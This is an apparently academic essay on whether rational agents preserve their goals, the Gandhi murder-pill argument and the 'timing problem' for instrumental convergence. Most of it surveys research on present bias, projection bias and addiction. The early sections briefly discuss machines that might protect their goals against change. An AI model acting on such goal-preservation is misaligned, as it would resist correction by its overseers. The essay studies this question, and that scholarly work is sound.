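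Marian's case is harder, because she still wants a blue wall when she decides not to press the button that would preserve her goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* anticipates this kind of objection and answers it with an exception. Normally an agent is at fault if it ensures today that it will lack something it needs tomorrow, so Marian would be irrational to throw away the paint. The exception is when she will lack the goal itself, because then she never fails at a goal she has.

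The critic who put forward Marian's case replied that people are irrational when they don't take the necessary means to an end they still have, not when they merely fail to achieve it, which can happen through bad luck. This reply seems stronger than the exception it argues against. On the first day, Marian wants to avoid a white wall, and she would end up with one whether she lost the paint or the desire. The wide-scope view doesn't make her rational either. She could satisfy it by giving up her goal before deciding about the button, but in the story she still has the goal when she decides.

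The exception makes sense if Marian's aim is to avoid failing at her goals rather than to have a blue wall. The dispute therefore depends on which values she uses to judge the future. Suppose a blue wall is worth 1 point by her present values. If she judges the future by those values, pressing the button is worth 1 and not pressing it is worth 0, so she presses. Now suppose she scores each day by what she will want on that day, as the hedonistic agent does, and that without the button she will want only to sit in the garden. Not pressing is then worth at least as much as pressing, and she might prefer it because sitting in the garden is easier to achieve.

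Southan suggested another possibility in the discussion. An agent might judge the future by its current goal but still treat failures as irrelevant if they occur after it has lost that goal. Marian would then expect no relevant failures whether or not she pressed the button, so she would have no reason to prefer either option.

A small difference is enough to break the tie, though. If pressing the button takes any effort, Marian won't press it. If she has a one in ten chance of ruining the wall even if she keeps her goal, keeping it brings an expected 0.1 failures and dropping it brings none. Southan could fairly object that the paper is about what rationality forbids, and that nobody has to minimise failures. But an agent has to choose by some standard, and one that chose only by expected failures would drop every goal it wasn't certain to achieve.

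The same difference shows up in what agents would demand or give up for a change of values. The realistic chess agent would demand more than 5 points to type the command. The hedonistic agent values the rewrite at 10 points and staying as it is at 6, so it would give up as many as 4 points for the chance to be rewritten. If Marian counted only failures at goals she still had, she would give up her goals for something as small as a cup of coffee.

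Another participant objected that something an agent doesn't care about achieving is not a goal. For example, someone who tells their boss they have a goal of finishing a report, but has no desire to finish it, doesn't have much of a goal. Southan agreed that this part of the argument needed more work and was writing another paper about it.

Southan also found it plausible that people will build machines that judge the future by their present values, because humans mostly judge it that way and nobody has a good plan for making very useful machines that don't. That would be a reason to expect such machines to protect their goals, but the reason would depend on how people build them.

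Southan mentions two reasons people can have to keep a goal, other than that keeping it helps them achieve it. The first is moral. Someone who believes that killing is wrong has a moral reason not to become a killer, so Gandhi's refusal is poor evidence about what instrumental rationality alone requires. The second is well-being. A person's life may go worse without a certain goal, whereas a machine might have no well-being to lose. A drug user who stops caring about her health can still be criticized on both grounds.

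The timing problem best fits people who already accept that their values may change, rather than addicts. A boy of sixteen plans to become a marine biologist, suspects that university will change his mind, and goes anyway. At twenty he is studying law and doesn't feel that he has failed. The change was not corruption, because he had wanted to be a marine biologist only if he went on wanting it, so the change was not contrary to his earlier values.

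## When later selves weigh time differently

An agent that doesn't discount the future at a constant rate can overturn its own plans even if its goals never change. The theorem about realistic agents rules this out by assuming a constant rate. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) worked out what happens without that assumption.

Strotz imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over the coming years in the way that looks best today, and who can reconsider later. Strotz showed that the consumer will generally abandon the plan, even if every forecast of future desires and means turns out to be right.

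Strotz explains this with a glass of champagne on 26 September. A person might give that date more weight because it is their birthday, or less because it is far off. The birthday matters as much in January as in August, but the distance shrinks every day. If the weights depend on distance, the balance between two dates can shift as both come closer. Strotz proved that only a constant discount factor prevents this shift, and Lattimore and Hutter later found the same condition.

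He compares the consumer to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next brother takes over. All the brothers give some weight to one another's welfare. The brother now in charge can undo his predecessor's arrangements even if they have the same tastes, because he favours different brothers.

### The present-bias formula

Present bias is extra weight on whatever is immediate. Economists usually write it as

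value at time t = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …),

where u is the utility the agent gets at each moment, δ is an ordinary discount factor and β is a number below 1. Phelps and Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next, and David Laibson later applied it to a single person. Everything after the present moment gets multiplied by β once, however far away it is. If β is 1, the formula reduces to constant discounting.

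O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) describes someone choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Suppose β is 0.5 and there is no other discounting. In February both jobs are in the future, so β halves their weights to 3.5 and 4, and the person chooses the seven hours. On 1 April the seven hours count in full while the eight still count for only 4, so the person puts the work off. Any β below 7/8 produces this reversal.

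The choices of an agent with present bias depend on how biased it expects its later selves to be. A naive agent believes they will have no present bias (β = 1), so it expects them to carry out the plan that looks best today. A sophisticated agent knows they will have the same β it has, so it predicts what they will do and chooses its best action given that prediction. A partly naive agent knows its later selves will be biased but underestimates how much.

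Strotz's sophisticated agent looks for the best plan among those it will actually follow. It can also try to restrict its later selves' choices, as Ulysses did when he had his crew bind him before they sailed past the Sirens, but this isn't always possible.

### How correct foresight can bring a lapse forward

A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices exactly and acts on the prediction, which is all the foresight that the argument about Gandhi requires. Yet it can give in sooner than a naive agent would.

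Suppose that giving in to an urge to drink is worth 2 tonight and 10 tomorrow, and that drinking on either night forfeits a later benefit worth 16. β is 0.5, and there is no other discounting.

| Agent | Tonight | Tomorrow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias (β = 1) | Abstaining 16, drinking 12 | Abstaining 16, drinking 10 | Sober on both nights |
| Naive | Abstaining 8, drinking 7 | Abstaining 8, drinking 10 | Drinks tomorrow |
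| Sophisticated | Abstaining 5, drinking 7 | Drinks in any case | Drinks on both nights |

The naive agent expects to stay sober tomorrow, so tonight it values abstaining at half of 16, or 8. It values drinking on both nights at 2 plus half of 10, or 7, so it abstains. Tomorrow, the urge counts for its full 10 and the later benefit still counts for 8, so the agent drinks.

The sophisticated agent foresees this. It knows that if it abstains tonight, it will still drink tomorrow, which is worth 5 to it now (half of 10). Drinking tonight as well is worth 7, so it gains nothing by abstaining and drinks tonight.

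In this example, the earlier lapse does no harm in itself. Without discounting, the sophisticated agent's utilities add up to 12 and the naive agent's to 10. But suppose tonight's drink also strengthens later cravings, causing extra harm worth 3. The sophisticated agent counts this harm as 1.5 and still drinks, because 5.5 is more than 5. Its undiscounted total is now 9, below the naive agent's 10.

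If the sophisticated agent could choose tomorrow's policy tonight, as the agents in the theorem can, it would choose to stay sober, because tonight it values two sober nights at 8. Being able to choose future policies would therefore help this agent, even though it gives the agents in the theorem more ways to harm themselves.

### Waiting for a better film

In the main example in *Doing It Now or Later*, a cinema shows four films on successive Saturdays, and a viewer has a coupon for one of them. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the viewer, whose β is 0.5. Someone without present bias would wait for the last film. The naive viewer plans to do the same and skips the first two, but sees the third because it is worth 8 that day, while the last film, discounted by half, is worth only 6.5.

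The sophisticated viewer sees the worst film. They know they would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second Saturday they would compare a film worth 5 with half of 8, and would go. Knowing that too, on the first Saturday they compare a film worth 3 with half of 5, and they go at once. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this unwinding. Foresight leaves this viewer much worse off, with a film worth 3 when the naive viewer gets one worth 8.

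The result reverses if the viewer has to miss a film to write a report. Someone without present bias writes it on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. The naive viewer puts it off every week, always expecting to write it the next Saturday, and misses the best film. The sophisticated viewer realises on the second Saturday that waiting would mean missing the best film, a loss of 6.5 even after β halves it, so they write the report then and miss a film worth 5.

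Foresight makes waiting look worse in both cases, because the sophisticated viewer doesn't trust their later selves. This helps with an unpleasant task that they should do soon and hurts with a treat that they should save. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that even a β very close to 1 can then do great damage. With unpleasant tasks, only the naive are at risk, because they can delay many times at a small loss each time. With treats, only the sophisticated are at risk, because their unwinding can run through many small steps. (O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that a little uncertainty about one's own future behaviour might interrupt the unwinding, but they didn't work this out.)

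Their results change when today's choice affects what a later self can do. Suppose a viewer has two coupons, must use both, and can choose from three films worth 6, 11 and 21. The naive viewer uses one coupon on the first film, meaning to save the other for the last, but then uses it on the second. The sophisticated viewer knows that if they see the first film, they will use their other coupon on the second. They skip the first, which forces them to see the second and third, and they get 32 instead of 17. With only one coupon, the sophisticated viewer would have used it on the first film.

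### Expecting to give in to a drug

Both effects occur in addiction, and *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) sets out when each is stronger. In its model, a user decides in each period whether to take a drug or abstain. As in Becker and Murphy's model, past use makes the user worse off and makes abstaining more painful.

In one of their examples, an addiction lasts only until the first period of abstinence. Someone who took the drug last period loses 3 if they take it again and, because of withdrawal, 12 if they abstain. β is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, so harm in the next period counts for 0.45 of its full size.

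Suppose first that a dose always gives pleasure worth 1.7. The naive agent believes that if it took the drug now, it would quit in the next period and suffer a loss of 12. It values that loss at 5.4 today, which is more than 1.7, so it abstains now and in every later period. The sophisticated agent expects to use the drug later whatever it does now. It therefore expects never to go through withdrawal, and weighs a dose today against only the 3 it will lose as a continuing user. It values that loss at 1.35 today, which is less than 1.7, so it takes the drug and goes on taking it.

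Under its current values, including its bias, the sophisticated agent rates lifetime abstinence at 0 and lifetime use at −4.15. It would much rather abstain for life, but it doesn't believe its later selves would. Abstaining today and using the drug from tomorrow on is worth −4.5, which is worse than starting today, so the agent starts today. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this the pessimism effect, in which correctly predicting that one will give in later makes abstaining now less worthwhile.

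The agent is pessimistic because it reasons backwards from the last period of its life, when a dose does no later harm and the agent will therefore take it. This weakens the reason to abstain in the period before, and so on back to the present. If life had no last period, an agent might also abstain because it believed that a single dose would end its restraint for good. O'Donoghue and Rabin exclude this possibility and acknowledge that this makes sophisticated agents look worse.

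Now suppose the drug is worth 8 in the first period, perhaps because of youth or a bereavement, and only 1 in each later period. The naive agent takes it because it expects to quit straight afterwards and counts the resulting loss as only 5.4. In the next period, another dose leaves it 10 better off at that moment than withdrawal would, and it expects to quit the period after, so it keeps putting off quitting and never does. The sophisticated agent knows it wouldn't quit. It counts the loss from a lifelong addiction as 9, which is more than 8, so it never starts. This is the incentive effect, in which an agent abstains now so that its later selves will be in a position to abstain too.

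O'Donoghue and Rabin derive a condition that decides between the two effects. The pessimism effect is stronger if

x ≥ βδΔ,

where x is what a dose is worth to someone who isn't addicted, and Δ is the later harm from one dose to someone who will go on using the drug regardless. In the example, βδΔ is 0.45 × 3, or 1.35. A steady temptation of 1.7 exceeds it, so the sophisticated agent thinks addiction is inevitable and uses the drug at least as much as a naive agent would. If the temptation changes with age, the level that counts is the one it eventually settles at. A temptation that settles at 1 is below 1.35, and then the sophisticated agent never takes the drug when a naive agent in the same position would abstain.

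When the temptation stays constant, foresight makes an unaddicted person more likely to develop a lasting habit. But it makes a heavily addicted person more likely to quit, because an addicted person without foresight keeps planning to quit tomorrow.

O'Donoghue and Rabin think that most addictive products lose their intrinsic appeal as people get older, at least for people who aren't already hooked. If so, addiction usually isn't inevitable and foresight usually protects people. They conclude that present bias is a plausible cause of severely harmful addiction only when people are partly unaware of it. They illustrate this with a trauma that makes abstaining painful for one period. With β at 0.8 and δ at 0.95, their formulas imply that the resulting addiction can harm a sophisticated agent by at most 1.25 times the pain of abstaining through the trauma. It can harm a naive agent 6 times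 as much.

Smokers' responses to cigarette prices give some support to this emphasis on naivety. A patient smoker who expects to smoke for life should respond much more to a permanent price rise than to one that lasts a year. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, a crude one in which people either smoke or don't, the response should be about 20 times as large when δ is 0.95. Becker, Grossman and Murphy estimated in 1994 that it was at most 1.35 times as large. Rational smokers would respond like this only if they discounted the future at between 56 and 223 percent a year. A naive smoker who always expects to quit soon could ignore next year's prices without being that impatient.

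### Choices made in advance and on the day

The models assume that people's preferences reverse as the moment of choice arrives. In a 1984 study, Jay Christensen-Szalanski looked for this reversal in childbirth. He asked a small group of women about anaesthesia roughly a month before labour, in early labour, in active labour and about a month after the birth. They preferred to avoid anaesthesia before labour and in its early stage. In active labour their preference shifted towards avoiding pain, and after the birth it tended to shift back.

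The return of the earlier preference suggests that the reversal was temporary, but present bias may not have caused it. A woman who had underestimated the pain would also change her mind, with good reason, once she felt it.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, could better separate the two explanations. They asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to choose a free snack to receive in a week, either fruit or something less healthy, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. A week later the researchers came back, said nothing about the earlier choice, and let people take whatever they wanted.

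About half of the employees had chosen fruit in advance. Roughly seven in ten of them switched to an unhealthy snack on the day, but only about one in twenty of those who had chosen an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. If people had simply been unsure what they wanted, the switches should have been more balanced.

Read and van Leeuwen also varied how hungry people were at each choice, by visiting either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. Fifty people made both choices just after lunch, so they could forecast how much they would want chocolate from how much they wanted it already. Yet 37 of them chose fruit in advance, and 62 percent of those switched. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the desire is because they feel it as they promise, but they ask their later selves for restraint that they won't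 practise now.

This is good evidence that a reversal doesn't require a mistake about the strength of a desire. It is weaker evidence about foresight, because nobody asked the employees to predict what they would take if they could choose again. Some of them may also have chosen fruit in advance to make a good impression, which is easy when the snack is a week away.

### The dispute over money

Economists have mostly measured present bias with money. In a typical experiment, subjects say what sum today would be as good as $50 in a month, and what sum in a month would be as good as $50 in two months. People who name a smaller sum for today seem to have a present bias. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin reported in 2006 that 47 percent of their subjects answered inconsistently, but only about 60 percent of the inconsistencies pointed toward present bias.

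*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) gives several reasons to distrust such results. A person may prefer cash today because they doubt the experimenter will pay later. When researchers made sure later payments were reliable and no more trouble to collect than immediate ones, the inconsistency almost disappeared on average. Money also doesn't have to be spent on the day it arrives. Someone with savings or a credit card can take whichever payment is larger and still buy dinner tonight. The u in the present-bias formula stands for enjoyment or discomfort at a particular moment, so a choice between two payments may reveal little about β.

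Augenblick and colleagues therefore asked people to schedule boring work. Over seven weeks, 102 participants at Berkeley transcribed blurry, meaningless Greek text and completed rows in Tetris. In the first week, they divided tasks between the second and third weeks, at various exchange rates between early and late tasks. In the second week, when some of the work was due that day, they divided the same tasks again. They received $100 at the end if they completed everything and $10 otherwise, so moving work around didn't change their pay.

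An earlier version of *Working over Time* reports that participants assigned about 9 percent more work to a given day when they chose a week in advance than when they chose on the day itself. They had to do ten tasks of each kind every week before making any choice, so they were equally familiar with the tedium both times. The same people showed almost no present bias when they chose between cash payments. The version published in 2015 also reports very limited inconsistency for money and considerably more for effort.

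Most later experiments have also found present bias on average, and less of it for money than for effort. A meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer supports this difference. So the weak results for money are little evidence against present bias, but they remove much of the older evidence for it, which came from choices between payments.

The size of the effect also depends on the experiment's design. Augenblick and colleagues carried out only one of each participant's decisions, so someone choosing on the day knew that the choice might never take effect. Reddinger (2025) tested whether this uncertainty matters by having workers divide about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks. They chose two days in advance and again when the work was about to start. Reddinger found far greater present bias when the immediate consequence was certain. The 9 percent may therefore understate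 how much people revise their plans outside the laboratory, where a drink in someone's hand is usually both immediate and certain.

These results don't show whether people foresee their reversals. In an experiment published in 2019, Augenblick and Rabin asked participants how much dull transcription they would do at different wages, both immediately and on later dates. They also asked participants to predict their own later choices, and paid them more for accurate predictions. The choices implied a β of about 0.83, but the predictions implied that participants expected their later selves to have a β close to 1, so on average they were nearly naive about their bias.

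People have little chance to learn about themselves from transcribing letters for a few weeks, but a smoker who has failed to quit three times may forecast the next attempt more accurately. O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that experience always improves such forecasts. They point out that people can know they tend to be overoptimistic about finishing projects and still be overoptimistic about the current one.

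## When the forecast gets the strength of new desires wrong

A patient on painkillers who expects craving to feel like missing a morning coffee foresees that her desires may change but underestimates how strong the new ones will be. Even if she discounts the future at a constant rate and acts on her best judgement, she can accept a change that she would have refused if she had known how strong the craving would be.

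Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, call this error projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how closely future desires will resemble present ones. People usually predict the direction of the change correctly but underestimate its size. A shopper who has just eaten knows she will be hungrier by evening but still buys too little for dinner.

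### The formula and a worked case

Let u(c, s) be the utility a person gets from consuming c in state s, where the state might be hunger, a mood or an addiction. Someone who is now in state s′ and tries to predict that utility arrives at

predicted utility = (1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′),

where α is a number from 0 to 1. The prediction is a weighted average of the true future utility and the utility that the same consumption would give today. If α is 0, the prediction is correct, as it is for Becker and Murphy's rational addict. If α is 1, the person expects to go on wanting exactly what they want now, much as the ignorant agent expects its present policy to make all its later choices.

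Suppose a month on a drug gives pleasure worth 10. At the end of the month, the user must either quit for good or carry on. Quitting is no loss for a user without a craving and a loss of 16 for a user with one. Carrying on damages the user's health, which is a loss of 12 with or without a craving.

| | Correct forecast (α = 0) | Partial error (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of quitting | 16 | 8 |
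| Expected choice after a month | Carry on, losing 12 | Quit, losing 8 |
| Value of starting | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Decision | Refuse | Start |

The person with the partial error starts, intending to quit. When the month ends, she has the craving and feels its full cost of 16. Carrying on costs only 12, so she carries on. Any α above 0.375 makes starting look worthwhile, so this can happen even if her estimate of the craving isn't wildly wrong.

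Loewenstein and colleagues point out that a person can underestimate both the harm an addiction will do and how much they will want the drug. They consider the second mistake more dangerous because it makes a short period of use look safe. In their example, a stressed undergraduate starts smoking and plans to quit after graduation, but by then she is addicted. A Gandhi with projection bias would know that the pill creates an urge to kill, but might expect to be able to resist it. He might then take the pill if someone offered him enough money for the poor.

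Loewenstein and colleagues assume that a person with projection bias always expects to follow their current plan, as a naive agent with present bias does. The naive agent is wrong because it misjudges how impatient it will be, while a person with projection bias misjudges what they will want, and can make this mistake without being impatient at all.

### Asking about the same moment from two states

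A researcher can detect projection bias by asking people about the same future situation when they are in different states. If their forecasts are accurate, their present state should make no difference.

In Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, employees chose a snack to be delivered later. Among those who would be hungry when it arrived, 78 percent chose an unhealthy snack if they were hungry when choosing, compared with 56 percent if they had just eaten. Among those who would have just eaten when it arrived, the figures were 42 and 26 percent. The employees took their future hunger into account, but their present hunger also affected their choices.

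Loewenstein and colleagues suggest treating people's choices as their true preferences when their hunger at the time of choosing matched the hunger they expected when eating. By that measure, hunger raises the share choosing unhealthy snacks by 52 points, from 26 to 78 percent, but people who had just eaten anticipated only 30 points of that increase. That would put α at about 0.4, though this is only a rough estimate because a share of people is not a utility.

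However, those choices were probably not true preferences, because present bias also seems to have influenced them. Many people who had chosen fruit switched to an unhealthy snack on the day, even though they were no hungrier than when they had chosen.

Badger, Bickel and colleagues (2007) tried a similar test with 13 people who had given up heroin and were taking buprenorphine, a substitute opioid. Over eight weeks, the participants made real choices between cash and an extra dose, either of which they would receive five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They chose either just before a scheduled dose, when they were craving it, or just after. Jarrett (2007), in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*, reports that they valued the extra dose at a median of $60 when craving and $35 when sated. They would be equally short of the drug in five days however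 they felt when choosing, so an accurate forecast would have produced the same price both times.

Craving also makes people more impatient, but this probably doesn't explain the misforecasts in the buprenorphine study. Giordano, Bickel and Loewenstein (2002), in *Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin*, found that deprivation makes patients discount both delayed heroin and delayed money more steeply. In the buprenorphine study, the cash and the dose would arrive on the same day, so impatience should have made both less attractive. Impatience may help explain why craving participants valued the extra dose at $75 when they could have it immediately, a choice that required no forecast.

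The sample was only 13 people, but they made repeated choices with real consequences, so the result is stronger evidence than 13 questionnaire answers would be. It is decent evidence that some people with long experience of opioids misjudge their own craving. It can't establish how common the error is among addicts or how large it typically is, and replacing a few participants could have changed the medians a good deal. All 13 were in treatment, and none was deciding whether to start using a drug or go back to one.

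A larger experiment found the same kind of error in smokers. Sayette and colleagues (2008), in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, assigned 98 smokers to three groups. The first group went 12 hours without smoking before the first session, where they held a lit cigarette but didn't smoke it. The second group smoked right up to the start of the session and, according to Yong (2008) in *Smokers underestimate nicotine cravings*, held a roll of tape instead. Both groups stated the smallest payment they would accept to delay smoking by five minutes in a second session, when everyone would be craving a cigarette. The third group attended only the second session, as a comparison group that had made no forecast.

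At the second session, the smokers could revise their price. Nearly half of those who had made their forecast while calm now wanted more money, according to *Trouble Quitting?*, a University of Pittsburgh press release on the study. Only a quarter of those who had made it while craving wanted more, and on average that group slightly lowered its price.

About a quarter of the smokers who were craving when they made the forecast also raised their price, so the calm state accounts for only about half of the increases in the calm group. Slightly more than half of the calm group didn't raise their price. The participants also had no interest in quitting, and the delay was only five minutes. The study gives good evidence that smokers underestimate craving when they are calm, but it doesn't show that a better estimate would have kept anyone from smoking. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*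 notes that researchers have found similar gaps for thirst and for embarrassing public performances, so the error isn't limited to addicts.

### Why experience doesn't cure the error

Even someone who has been through withdrawal many times may not know what it is like, partly because people remember having had a craving better than they remember its strength. The University of Pittsburgh release gives this as part of the explanation for smokers' mistakes. The smokers who made their forecast while craving did well, but they could base it on what they were feeling at the time, so their success doesn't show that they would have remembered the feeling a week later, after a cigarette.

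People can also learn to correct a mistake without learning what caused it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants made take-it-or-leave-it offers to the owners of an object. People tend to value a thing more once they own it, and the bidders underestimated this, so their first offers were too low. Over five rounds with feedback, they raised their bids towards the most profitable level. The researchers then replaced the object with another of similar value, and the bids were too low again. Similarly, a drinker may learn that he can't walk past a certain pub without going in, but not foresee the same temptation when he agrees to meet a friend in a different one.

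Cravings also vary from day to day, which makes it hard to learn from failed attempts to quit. On a bad day, a smoker expects the craving to stay bad and may decide that quitting is hopeless. *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* cites earlier findings that smokers who are craving a cigarette overestimate how much they will want to smoke later. On a good day, he expects quitting to be easy, tries it, and fails when the craving returns. Even after suffering through that attempt, he will expect quitting to be easy on the next good day.

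Many people know about the error in general. They advise each other never to shop on an empty stomach, which Loewenstein and colleagues take as a sign that people are partly aware of their bias. But someone can follow that advice and still misjudge tonight's craving, because they can't learn from it how strong the craving will be.

### Young smokers' forecasts

Someone who has never been addicted has no memories of craving to draw on, so beginners should make larger mistakes in predicting how strong it will be. Loewenstein and colleagues cite 1994 figures on American high school students who predicted whether they would be smoking in five years. Among students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15 percent thought they might be. Five years later, 42 percent were still smoking and 28 percent smoked daily. Among students who smoked more than a pack a day, 68 percent expected to be smoking,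 and five years later 80 percent still smoked at least half a pack a day.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the people still smoking after five years had not expected to be. Of every 100 occasional smokers, 42 were still smoking, and at most 15 of those had expected it, so at least 27 of the 42, or 64 percent, had not. Of every 100 heavy smokers, 80 were still smoking heavily, and at most 68 of those had expected to be smoking, so the share who had not could be as low as 15 percent.

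The difference is large and in the direction that projection bias predicts, but the bias may not explain all of it. A student who knew how strong the craving would be could still have been too optimistic about resisting it. Loewenstein and colleagues raise this possibility, reasoning that heavy smokers already know what addiction is like, so if even they were too optimistic, part of the occasional smokers' error probably had some other cause. (The heavy smokers might also have had projection bias, if they answered just after a cigarette.) Students predicted what they would do, not how much they would want to smoke, so the survey can't separate these explanations.

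### What addicted anaesthesiologists show

Anaesthesiologists know far more about opioids than a high school student knows about nicotine, yet some become addicted to the drugs they give their patients. *Substance Use Disorder Among Anesthesiology Residents, 1975–2009* (Warner, Berge and colleagues, 2013) examined the records of 44,612 doctors who trained in the specialty in the United States and found evidence of a substance use disorder during training in 384 of them, or 0.86 percent. Where the records named a substance, 57 percent of these residents had used intravenous opioids, most often fentanyl. The median affected resident first used a substance about two and a half years into training, well after learning what such drugs do. Twenty-eight of the 384 died during training, all from causes related to substance use.

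The danger continues after training. *Substance Use Disorder in Physicians after Completion of Training in Anesthesiology* (Warner, Berge and colleagues, 2020) covers 601 anaesthesiologists who developed a substance use disorder later in their careers. By the last follow-up, 114 had died of a related cause.

These cases show that knowing how a drug works doesn't always keep people from becoming addicted to it. They show less about foresight, because nobody asked the doctors how strong they expected their own craving to be. A resident can know how quickly tolerance to fentanyl develops and still expect his future self to feel roughly as he does today.

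We also can't tell from these cases whether expert knowledge reduces the risk. Anaesthesiologists know more about opioids than most people, but they also handle them every day. Suppose that knowledge halves the risk of addiction and easy access triples it. Anaesthesiologists would then become addicted at one and a half times the usual rate, and their knowledge would look useless even though it was halving their risk. The low figure of 0.86 percent doesn't show that knowledge works either. Knowledge may have protected the other residents, but so may the fear of losing a medical licence, and some may never have felt tempted.

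To separate these effects, a study would have to compare doctors with similar access and exposure but different knowledge. Warner and colleagues report that there are no comparable published data for other specialties, and that the evidence of a higher risk among anaesthesiologists is only indirect. They also consider their count a lower limit, since training programmes often failed to report cases.

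Relapses are more informative because a doctor who relapses has felt the craving as well as studied it. Of the 310 residents whose disorder came to light during training and who survived the first episode, 91 relapsed. Warner and colleagues estimate that 43 percent of such survivors relapse within 30 years. In 12 of the 91 cases, the first sign of a relapse was the doctor's death. Some of these doctors may still have underestimated the next craving, as the buprenorphine patients did, but they very likely knew what another dose could lead to.

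### People who predict their lapses correctly

In some other settings, experienced people predict their own behaviour well but keep doing what they say they want to stop. A payday loan is a small, expensive loan that falls due on the borrower's next payday, and many people who repay one soon take out another. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Allcott, Kim, Taubinsky and Zinman asked payday borrowers how likely they were to borrow again over the next eight weeks, then checked whether they did. The average forecast was only a few percentage points too low. Inexperienced borrowers underestimated their future borrowing, but experienced ones were about right on average.

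The borrowers also valued a reward for staying out of debt at more than the money they expected to earn from it, which suggests that they wanted a reason not to borrow. Most of them borrowed again, even though they had foreseen the lapse and objected to it.

Phone users make somewhat larger errors, but not large enough to explain their behaviour. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) followed about 2,000 people, who only slightly underestimated how much they would use their phones. Yet participants who were given a way to limit their future use of certain apps used those apps about 16 percent less. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use.

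The argument about Gandhi requires agents to foresee how their choices will change what they want. People can forecast their phone use accurately without this foresight, by predicting next month's use from last month's. The phone users seem to have done something like this, with little attention to how their own choices were shaping their behaviour. When they learned that they would be paid to cut down in a later period, they barely cut down beforehand, although an earlier start would have weakened the habit.

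This also helps reconcile the findings on the borrowers and the buprenorphine patients. Someone who has relapsed five times can correctly predict a sixth relapse from the first five and still undervalue a dose whenever he is sated. His past relapses are a much better guide to what he will do than to how he will feel, and he may need to know how he will feel when he decides whether to keep the drug in the house.

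### How much bad forecasting can explain

A wrong forecast causes a fall only if a correct one would have led to a different choice. In the worked case, someone with an α of 0.5 starts the drug by mistake only if its pleasure is worth between 8 and 12. Below 8, they would refuse the drug even with the biased forecast. Above 12, they would take it even with a correct forecast, making the kind of trade Becker and Murphy describe. So more people probably misjudge a craving than fall because they misjudged it.

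Even with that allowance, bad forecasting could explain much of how people become addicted. At least 64 percent of the occasional smokers who were still smoking five years later hadn't expected to be, so bad forecasting could have mattered in most of those cases. It explains much less about people who have been through the cycle several times. The heavy smokers mostly expected to go on smoking, and the experienced borrowers made almost no error on average, though some individual errors may have cancelled out.

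The evidence would be stronger if researchers had asked people, before they first used a drug, how much they expected to crave it, and then followed them for years. The survey of high school students comes closest, but those students had already started smoking.

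## When cues and habits act without the forecast

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that an agent acts on its judgement. But something other than a correct forecast may sometimes determine what people do.

### A cue that takes over

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) assume that addicts often use drugs by mistake and that experience with a drug makes people sensitive to cues that trigger this mistaken use. They also assume that addicts foresee this danger and try to manage it.

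In each period of their model, a person starts in a "cold" mode and chooses how to spend the time, for example at a party, at home or in a clinic. Each choice carries some probability of meeting cues that switch the person into a "hot" mode, and past use raises that probability. In the hot mode, the person takes the drug regardless of what they would judge best. If they stay in the cold mode, they decide calmly whether to use, taking into account that using now makes the hot mode more likely later.

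Suppose, with invented figures, that a recovering drinker values a party at 3 and a lapse at −10. Her chance of entering the hot mode and drinking is 20 percent at the party and 5 percent at home. The party is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to her and staying in is worth −0.5, so she goes. Her forecast is correct and she acts on it, yet at one party in five she has a drink that she considers a mistake. If a few lapses raise the chances to 50 and 10 percent, the party is worth −2 and staying in is worth −1, so she stays in but still drinks one night in ten.

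The argument about Gandhi applies to her choice of evening but not to the drink. A sophisticated agent with present bias prefers the drink when the moment comes, whereas this woman never prefers it. The lapse itself is therefore not preference corruption, though it makes her more vulnerable to later cues.

The model explains relapse better than it explains a first dose. A drug's cues become dangerous only through experience of the drug, so someone who has never used it decides in the cold mode. If that person foresees the risk correctly and starts anyway, they have judged the drug worth the risk.

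### Wanting without liking

Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode may arise from a brain mechanism that the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993. They suggested that drugs can come to draw a person more strongly without becoming more enjoyable. They call this pull "wanting", with quotation marks to distinguish it from a considered desire, and call the pleasure itself liking.

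Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the rat experiments that led them to the theory. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the relevant brain areas never went to get food or water, but they still licked their lips when an experimenter put sugar solution in their mouths. Rats with boosted dopamine worked harder for food without showing more enjoyment of it. These results conflicted with what most researchers thought in the 1980s, which was that dopamine produced pleasure.

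According to the theory, repeated, intermittent drug use makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to the drug and its cues. This sensitisation can last for years after the person stops taking the drug. The stronger reaction comes in bursts, mostly when the person meets a cue in a place they associate with the drug. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, and begin to feel it as landing approaches.

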